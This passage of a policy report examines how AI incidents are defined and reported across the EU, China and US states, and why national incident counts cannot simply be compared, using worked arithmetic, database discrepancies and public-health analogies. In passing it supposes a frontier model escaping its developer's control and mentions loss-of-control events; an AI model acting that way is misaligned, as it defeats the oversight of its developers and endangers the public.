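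| China's Measures | Number of people affected; number and type of records exposed; direct economic loss; length of the outage; whether the network is critical infrastructure |

The OECD's basic facts and harm criteria would cover some of these questions. Others, such as the amount of computation used in training or the length of an outage in minutes, are relevant mainly under one country's law, and a general form will probably omit them unless its drafters add them deliberately. Figures are also more useful here than ratings, because the EU and China define "serious" differently, while a count of 12 injured people means the same in both. Assessors disagree even when they share a scale. Gomez and colleagues cite a study in which a language model and human reviewers rated severity differently in 20% of cases.

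Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between legal definitions, which countries must eventually reconcile because they create obligations, and classification schemes, which can coexist. The AI Incident Database already hosts several such schemes. A common reporting form can therefore include labels from several schemes without changing any country's legal definition. However, it cannot recover events that nobody had to report. For example, if California receives no report of a stolen model, it has no record of the theft to classify under the EU's definition.

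Whether near misses are reported also depends on the form's scope. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase that builds on the OECD's definition but counts near misses as incidents. A country using it would therefore collect reports that a country using the OECD's stricter definition would not. The proposal would also standardise how reports describe the type of incident, the harm, the technical data, those affected and the context.

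### Weak thresholds, withheld reports and secrecy

If countries negotiate a shared threshold, they may agree only on the weakest rule. The existing Chinese, European and American definitions have little in common, and none of the five events compared earlier clearly met all three. If governments agreed to notify each other only of what all of them already require companies to report, they would send very few warnings.

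An international duty to warn can be narrower than domestic law. The International Health Regulations, for example, let a country require doctors to report many more diseases than it must notify to WHO. AI rules could work similarly, with countries notifying each other of a short list of events, such as stolen model weights and loss of control, and keeping broader reporting rules at home. Companies might then lobby to cut national rules down to the international list, so a treaty could state that it sets only a minimum.

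Governments may also withhold reports, and no treaty can entirely prevent this. The best remedy in the health regulations is that WHO can use reports from other sources and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO used this process to question China in January 2020. An international body for AI could do the same with news reports and the work of independent researchers, who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki before the company disclosed them. This approach would not help with incidents that leave no public trace.

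Protecting those who report incidents from punishment might lead to more reports. Under international aviation rules, the purpose of investigating an accident is to prevent others, not to assign blame, and Gomez and colleagues consider this principle essential to aviation's high reporting rates. Governments could offer each other similar protection by promising not to ban a country's AI products merely because it sent a warning. However, many countries banned travel from South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant, which suggests that governments may break such promises when an incident frightens them.

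Confidentiality is the most immediate obstacle, because it can stop authorities from sharing information even when they want to. Article 78(5) of the AI Act partly addresses this by allowing, but not requiring, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in third countries where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate protection, and negotiating one takes far longer than most incidents last. Without an arrangement already in place, the AI Office could not lawfully use this provision to send an American or Chinese regulator the confidential parts of a company's report.

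California's SB 53 is even more restrictive. It lets Cal OES share reports with state and federal bodies but does not mention foreign authorities, so a warning to Europe would probably have to go through the federal government.

Authorities could avoid some of these delays by sending a warning first and the technical details later, under a confidentiality arrangement. Another government can start checking its own systems if it knows which product failed, what kind of harm it caused and whether the danger continues, and little of this is a trade secret. Similarly, the nuclear convention lets countries freely use the information they receive unless the sender provided it in confidence.

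## Whether incident counts from different countries can be compared

Once authorities collect reports, people will add them up and ask which country has the most AI incidents. Some would call the answer meaningless because each country counts different things. Sidhu and colleagues make a milder version of this point when they warn that inconsistent definitions limit how well anyone can compare incidents. The strong version has six steps:

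1. An official count includes only events that meet the country's legal definition.
2. Legal definitions differ greatly between countries.
3. Authorities also miss events that companies never detect, or detect but do not report, and the size of this loss differs between countries.
4. Two countries with the same amount of harm can therefore have very different counts.
5. The counts alone do not show how much of the difference comes from harm.
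6. Comparing them is therefore meaningless.

The first five steps of the argument hold, but the sixth goes too far, because people who compare counts usually have other information too. They can read each country's rule and find out when it changed, and sometimes they have an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. Some comparisons may still work with that information.

### How the same harm produces different counts

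A simple formula separates the causes of a high or low count:

expected reports = harmful events × share meeting the definition × share detected × share filed

"Harmful events" must have the same broad meaning in every country, such as the OECD's definition of an AI incident. The share detected is the proportion of qualifying events noticed by the company that must report them, and the share filed is the proportion of those noticed events that it reports. The formula leaves out false alarms and duplicate reports, so it describes a set of reports from which someone has already removed them.

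An official count depends on the number of harmful events, the share of them the law covers, the share of covered events that companies detect, and the share of detected events they report. Suppose a country receives 96 reports, and its companies detect 60% of covered events and report 80% of those. The reports could come from 200 harmful events if the law covers all of them, from 1,000 if it covers a fifth, or from 4,000 if it covers a twentieth. Nobody can calculate the number of harmful events from the count without knowing all three shares.

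Suppose two hypothetical countries have the same amount of harm. Country A has a broad reporting rule, while country B's rule covers only the most serious events.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Events that meet the definition | 200 | 5 |
| Share of these that companies detect | 60% | 90% |
| Share of detected events that they file | 80% | 90% |
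| Expected reports | 96 | About 4 |

Judging by the counts, A looks almost 24 times as dangerous as B. The difference in definitions alone would make A's count 40 times as high as B's, but B's better detection and filing narrow the gap. If harmful events in B then double while nothing changes in A, B can expect about 8 reports. A still reports about 12 times as many, even though B now has twice as many harmful events.

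Comparing only the events that both rules require companies to report removes the largest distortion, but it does not make the counts comparable. Suppose A's rule also covers all five of B's qualifying events, and A has five such events too. A can expect 2.4 reports of them and B about 4, so B now looks worse than A even though the two are equally safe.

This assumes that companies in A overlook core events as often as lesser ones. They may overlook core events less often, because a death is harder to miss than a wrongly rejected loan. If A's companies detected and filed core events as reliably as B's, the two expected counts would match, but an outsider would have to show that they were equally reliable.

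Counts this small also vary a lot by chance. Suppose A receives two core reports one year and B receives four. If each report were equally likely to come from either country, six reports would still split four to two, or more unevenly, about 69% of the time, so the difference between two and four is no evidence of a difference in risk. The counts would have to reach about 15 and 30 before a doubling passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

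### Two databases covering the same world

Real databases also produce different counts from the same harm. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both cover incidents worldwide, but the OECD's count for 2025 is about 13 times as high. The OECD has about 4,600 incidents and hazards for that year, according to the World Internet Conference. The AI Incident Database has 346 incidents according to TechRound, which cites the news site Cybernews, or 362 according to Globaia, which cites Stanford University's AI Index.

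Much of this gap probably comes from what each database includes. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sorts news automatically and keeps hazards as well as incidents. Its entries dated 1 December 2026 include a warning that advanced AI could wipe out $500 trillion of asset value, a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to launch a data centre into orbit. None of these had harmed anyone. People research and write up each case in the AI Incident Database, which limits how many it can add.

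Automatic sorting can also put an event in the wrong country. Two of the OECD's entries from 1 December seem to describe the same attack on Canadian government networks. One is labelled Canada, but the other, which combines the attack with a test on a simulated network in Britain, is labelled United Kingdom. A ranking by country would therefore include the Canadian attack in Britain's count.

Even the running totals can fall. The OECD's total was about 17,629 incidents and hazards when the newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,048, or 581 fewer, when the newest was dated 16 September. By early December it was about 19,533. The reason for the drop is unclear, but the OECD has been relabelling entries from before November 2024, when it switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models, and relabelling could remove some of them.

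The newest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in late September 2026 was numbered 1697, but that number is a label, not a stated total. Some new entries describe old events. In September 2026, for example, the database added a report about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, a case that made the news in 2022. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the numbers for past years keep changing, which may be why the two totals for 2025 differ.

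A country's incident count can rise because one person searched for incidents there. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database gained 148 entries between May and July. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search earlier local coverage for cases that foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country.

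The totals also depend on what companies count as an incident. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, using the word very broadly. Most are not known to have caused harm, so a count based on the OECD's definition of an AI incident would exclude them.

### Which governments have published counts

Mandatory company reports could eventually give better figures, but most countries do not collect them. Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that most jurisdictions do not legally require AI incident reporting and lack standard categories for it. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

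No authority that receives reports under the EU, Chinese or American state laws seems to have published a total yet, and California's first summary is not due until 2027.

The closest thing to an official count of AI incidents is the car crash data published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Since 2021, the agency has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Its first release on driver assistance, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months. Teslas were involved in 273 of them.

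The agency warned against using these figures to compare manufacturers. Tesla had far more such cars on the road than most competitors, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often learned of a crash only when a customer complained. Tesla's count was therefore high partly because a larger share of its crashes was detected, and a manufacturer that collected no data from its cars would have looked safer. The agency has since narrowed the reporting conditions, so later figures are not directly comparable with these.

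### Trends within one country

The growth rates of A's and B's counts can be compared even though their totals cannot, as long as each country's definition of an incident and the shares of incidents detected and filed stay the same. If A's count rises from 96 to 192 under these conditions, the number of harmful events of the kinds it covers has probably doubled.

The two databases give this some support, because their growth rates are much closer than their totals. The OECD's figure rose 70%, from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025. The AI Incident Database's total rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 (as reported by Stanford's AI Index) to 362 in 2025. But both databases depend heavily on journalists, so a surge of media interest could have inflated both counts. The World Internet Conference warns that growth in the OECD's records is not the same as growth in actual incidents.

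The more general objection is that the shares rarely stay constant. If A's companies install better monitoring and start detecting 90% of qualifying events, its count rises from 96 to 144 with no additional harm. This 50% increase is as large as the annual growth Booth (2026) reports for the AI Incident Database between 2022 and 2024.

Better detection and filing can raise a count only until every qualifying event is reported. Country A's companies already report 96 of 200 qualifying events, or 48%, so these improvements could raise the count to 200 at most. Two years of 50% growth would take it to 216, and part of that increase would need another explanation, such as more harm or a wider interpretation of the law. This limit can be calculated only if the starting share is known. If a database captures 2% of events, its total could grow fiftyfold without any increase in harm.

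Changes in the law create a similar problem, but statisticians know about them in advance. As the EU's high-risk rules take effect in stages, for example, an authority could keep a separate series for systems covered from the start. When a definition changes, the authority could classify one year's reports under both versions to show how much of any rise came from the new wording.

Narrow rules measure trends poorly. Even if B's harm never changes, it will receive eight or more reports by chance in about one year in twenty. If its harm doubles, it will still receive four or fewer in about one year in ten. California, New York and Illinois will probably have this problem for years because their definitions cover so few events.

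Growth rates are also of limited use for comparing countries, because the counts may cover different kinds of incident. A rise in country A might consist mostly of discrimination cases, while country B's rule covers only events close to a catastrophe. If both counts grew by 20%, that would reflect two unrelated problems worsening at the same rate.

### Comparing the mix of incidents

Another option is to compare each type of incident's share of reports instead of the totals. If fraud makes up half of one country's reports and a tenth of another's, the countries may need different policies, even if most incidents in both go unreported. The OECD does this with media coverage, tracking how it divides between 14 themes.

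Each incident type's share of the reports is reliable only if all types are equally likely to be counted, which is unlikely. Suppose a country has 100 injuries and 100 cases of discrimination, and companies report 80% of the injuries but only 10% of the discrimination. Injuries would make up 89% of the reports. A government that relied on these shares might conclude that discrimination was a minor problem, even though it was as common as injury.

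A legal definition can exclude a type of harm from the count entirely, as California's does for discrimination. Incident databases are biased too. TechRound reports that deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 incidents recorded in 2025. Journalists can easily find and illustrate a fake video of a celebrity, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that an AI system was involved.

Comparisons of incident severity are open to the same objection. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate incidents in the AI Incident Database for 13 kinds of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the sample may still be biased, because people submit the reports voluntarily. The scale also leaves out harm that builds up across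 many events, such as job losses.

A change in the mix of incidents reported within one country is more informative than a difference between two countries, because many of the biases stay the same. If the share of reports about medical systems doubles under an unchanged rule, the authority has good reason to investigate, but it should first check whether a hospital group has just improved its monitoring. The share can also double because other kinds of report have fallen, even if the number of medical reports hasn't changed.

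### When one definition contains another

Incident counts can support some conclusions without an estimate of under-reporting. If every event that meets country B's definition of an incident also meets country A's, then four confirmed reports in B prove that B had at least four incidents by A's definition, provided that false alarms and duplicates have been removed. Unreported incidents could only make the true number higher.

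Minimum counts are little help in judging which country is worse. A had at least 96 qualifying events and B had at least four, but B could have had 200, because its companies did not have to report most such events. A useful comparison would need either evidence from outside the reporting system or a maximum for B, which cannot be worked out from reports alone.

One law's definition of an incident rarely covers every event that another's does. California's law and the AI Act, for example, each cover events that the other leaves out. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act comes closer, because almost any event that met a state's definition would also have met the federal one.

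Researchers can also obtain a rough maximum by applying one definition to a broader collection of incidents. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 35% of incidents in the AI Incident Database as high-risk under the AI Act and another 3% as prohibited. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so it could apply to little more than a third of those incidents. The real proportion would be lower because many of them would not meet the article's harm requirement. This maximum applies to only one database and does not account for incidents missing from it.

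### What infant deaths and road deaths show

Health statisticians have faced the same problem with infant mortality. When a very small or premature baby briefly shows signs of life, some countries register a live birth, while others often record a stillbirth or nothing at all. Most of these babies die within hours, so countries that count them as live births record higher infant mortality.

Joseph and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of definition based versus pragmatic birth registration on international comparisons of perinatal and infant mortality*, found that babies under 500 grams made up fewer than one in 10,000 live births in some European countries and about 17 in 10,000 in the United States. When they left out babies under 1,000 grams, the ranking of countries by mortality changed substantially.

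Different definitions exaggerated the gap in infant mortality between the United States and other countries, but much of it was real. *International Comparisons of Infant Mortality and Related Factors* (MacDorman and colleagues, 2014) reports a US rate of 6.1 deaths per 1,000 live births in 2010, which put the country 26th in the OECD. Excluding births before 24 weeks of pregnancy lowered the rate to 4.2, still about twice the rates in Finland, Sweden and Denmark.

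This is good evidence that some comparisons remain meaningful despite different definitions. But rich countries register nearly all births and infant deaths, so little else needs correcting once the definitions match. They can also divide deaths by births to get a rate. Few authorities know how many medical images or job applications AI systems processed last year, and without such figures a large country will usually look more dangerous than a small one.

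For road deaths, statisticians convert figures from one definition to another. The international standard counts people who die within 30 days of a crash, but some countries stop counting sooner. The World Health Organization has used standard factors to adjust their figures:

| Deaths that the country counts | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| At the scene or within 24 hours | 1.30 |
| Within 3 days | 1.15 |
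| Within 7 days | 1.08 |
| Within 30 days | 1.00 |

These factors work because the definitions differ only in how long after a crash a death still counts, and researchers know roughly how many victims die on each day. A similar factor might work for two countries that both count data leaks but set different minimum sizes. No factor can turn reports of stolen model weights into an estimate of discrimination. California's count for biased hiring tools is zero, so multiplying it by a factor cannot produce an estimate either.

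Even a good conversion factor corrects only for differences in definition. China reported 58,022 road deaths for 2016, counting people who died within seven days of a crash. The factor of 1.08 raises this to about 62,700, but WHO estimated about 256,000. That estimate is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, missing records mattered far more than the difference between 7 and 30 days. The gap arose even though deaths are much easier to notice than most AI incidents.

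### Correcting for incidents that nobody reported

Comparing common-core events therefore requires an estimate of under-reporting. In the invented example, A's companies report 48% of core events and B's report 81%. Dividing each country's reported figure by its reporting rate gives five events for both (2.4 / 0.48 and 4.05 / 0.81). The two countries are equally safe, even though their reported figures differ under the shared definition.

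Real authorities do not know these percentages, but they can estimate them by comparing two lists, a method biologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose an authority has reports of 60 incidents, and journalists have independently found 40, of which 24 are also in the authority's reports. The authority then knows about 60% of the incidents the journalists found. If it also knows about 60% of all incidents, its 60 reports suggest a total of about 100.

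The method requires the two lists to be independent, but lists of AI incidents often are not, because press coverage can prompt a company to report. Spectacular incidents are also more likely to reach both lists. Both effects increase the overlap, so the estimated total will be too low. If the overlap were 40 instead of 24, the method would suggest that the authority had found every incident.

Inspectors could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of company logs or hospital records for unreported incidents. This costs more, and it works only where records exist, so inspectors would find little at a company that deletes its logs after a month.

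A correction also magnifies random variation. Dividing A's two reports by 0.48 suggests about four core events, but two reports are compatible with an average of anywhere from 0.2 to 7 reports a year. The same division widens that range to between 0.5 and 15 events. If the 48% is a guess, the range is wider still.

Too few events may be reportable under all of the actual laws to support a comparison between countries. An event that met the Chinese, European and American definitions would have to be extreme, such as a frontier model that escapes its developer's control, shuts down a critical network for hours and causes a death. Several countries could report no such events for years. A year with no reports is compatible with an average of up to three events a year, so zero counts in several countries would not show that they were equally safe.

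### Whether more reports mean worse safety

Hospitals have collected incident reports for decades, and researchers have tested whether the number of reports reflects the quality of care. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in nursing units at two American hospitals. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but more errors were detected in their units. Staff there seemed less afraid to admit mistakes, which probably explains the higher numbers.

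Larger studies from England also found that high numbers of reports do not indicate poor care. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found that hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in staff surveys, but found no clear link between reporting rates and death rates. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) found no association with mortality or patient satisfaction either, and advised against judging hospitals by how much they report.

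These results show that a higher number of reports is not a reliable sign of either better or worse care. A study by Classen and colleagues (2011) suggests why. They searched 795 patient records from three American hospitals for signs of harm. Their main method found 354 adverse events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. When staff report about one event in a hundred, a hospital that persuades them to report two in a hundred will double its count even if no more patients are harmed.

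Laws in the EU, China and the American states make incident reports compulsory for AI companies and attach penalties. This should raise the share of detected incidents that companies report. It may do less to raise the share of incidents they detect, since a company can truthfully say that it did not know about an incident it never looked for. If companies face penalties for what they report but not for weak monitoring, they have a reason to keep their monitoring weak.

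Hospital managers can learn more from incident counts by looking at how serious the reported events are. When staff become more willing to speak up, reports of minor events and near misses tend to grow faster than reports of deaths, which were already difficult to hide. A rise concentrated in deaths is more worrying. Most AI reporting laws do not produce the data needed for this check, because they do not require companies to report minor events.

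### What follows for pledges and rankings

A government that promises to halve its AI incident count can do so without preventing any harm. Country A could cut its count from 96 to 48 by narrowing its reporting rules to cover 100 events instead of 200. It could get the same result by ending inspections of companies, so that the share of events they detect falls from 60% to 30%. Even an honest government might miss the target if it improves safety and monitoring together. If A prevented a quarter of its harmful events while raising detection to 90%, its count would rise from 96 to 108.

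Police statistics show how targets can distort a count. In 2014, inspectors estimated that police forces in England and Wales had failed to record 19% of the crimes the public reported to them, and listed pressure to meet targets among the causes. When the forces began recording crime more fully, their violence figures rose sharply. A national survey that asks people about their experience of crime showed no similar rise, which indicated that the police figures had risen because of better recording rather than more violence.

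A better pledge would name a specific harm and a measurement that the government cannot easily influence. A health ministry could promise to halve serious injuries from AI-supported diagnosis and have independent researchers estimate them each year from a random sample of patient records. It would have to define "serious injury" at the start, keep to that definition, and also report the number of diagnoses. Until a government has a baseline estimate of this kind, it can more credibly promise to find a larger share of incidents and accept that the official count will rise.

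International rankings create the same incentive on a larger scale. In a ranking by number of reports, A would rank worst even after B's harm had doubled. This would give A's government a strong reason to narrow its definition, and B's government no reason to widen its own. The pressure may be greatest on countries that host large AI companies, because a high count could discourage foreign customers or lead to import restrictions.

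The same effect could occur among individual companies. So few developers meet the thresholds in the American state laws that one company that reports openly could account for most of a state's reports. If investors or officials treated its record as the worst, they would discourage the others from looking closely for incidents.

It would make more sense to rank countries by how well their reporting systems work. One possible measure is the share of publicly known incidents that companies had reported before outsiders revealed them. Companies could raise this share by reporting sooner. If the list of incidents came from independent researchers, a government could not raise the share simply by narrowing its legal definition of an incident. The measure would still miss events that leave no trace outside a company, so it would need to be paired with random inspections.
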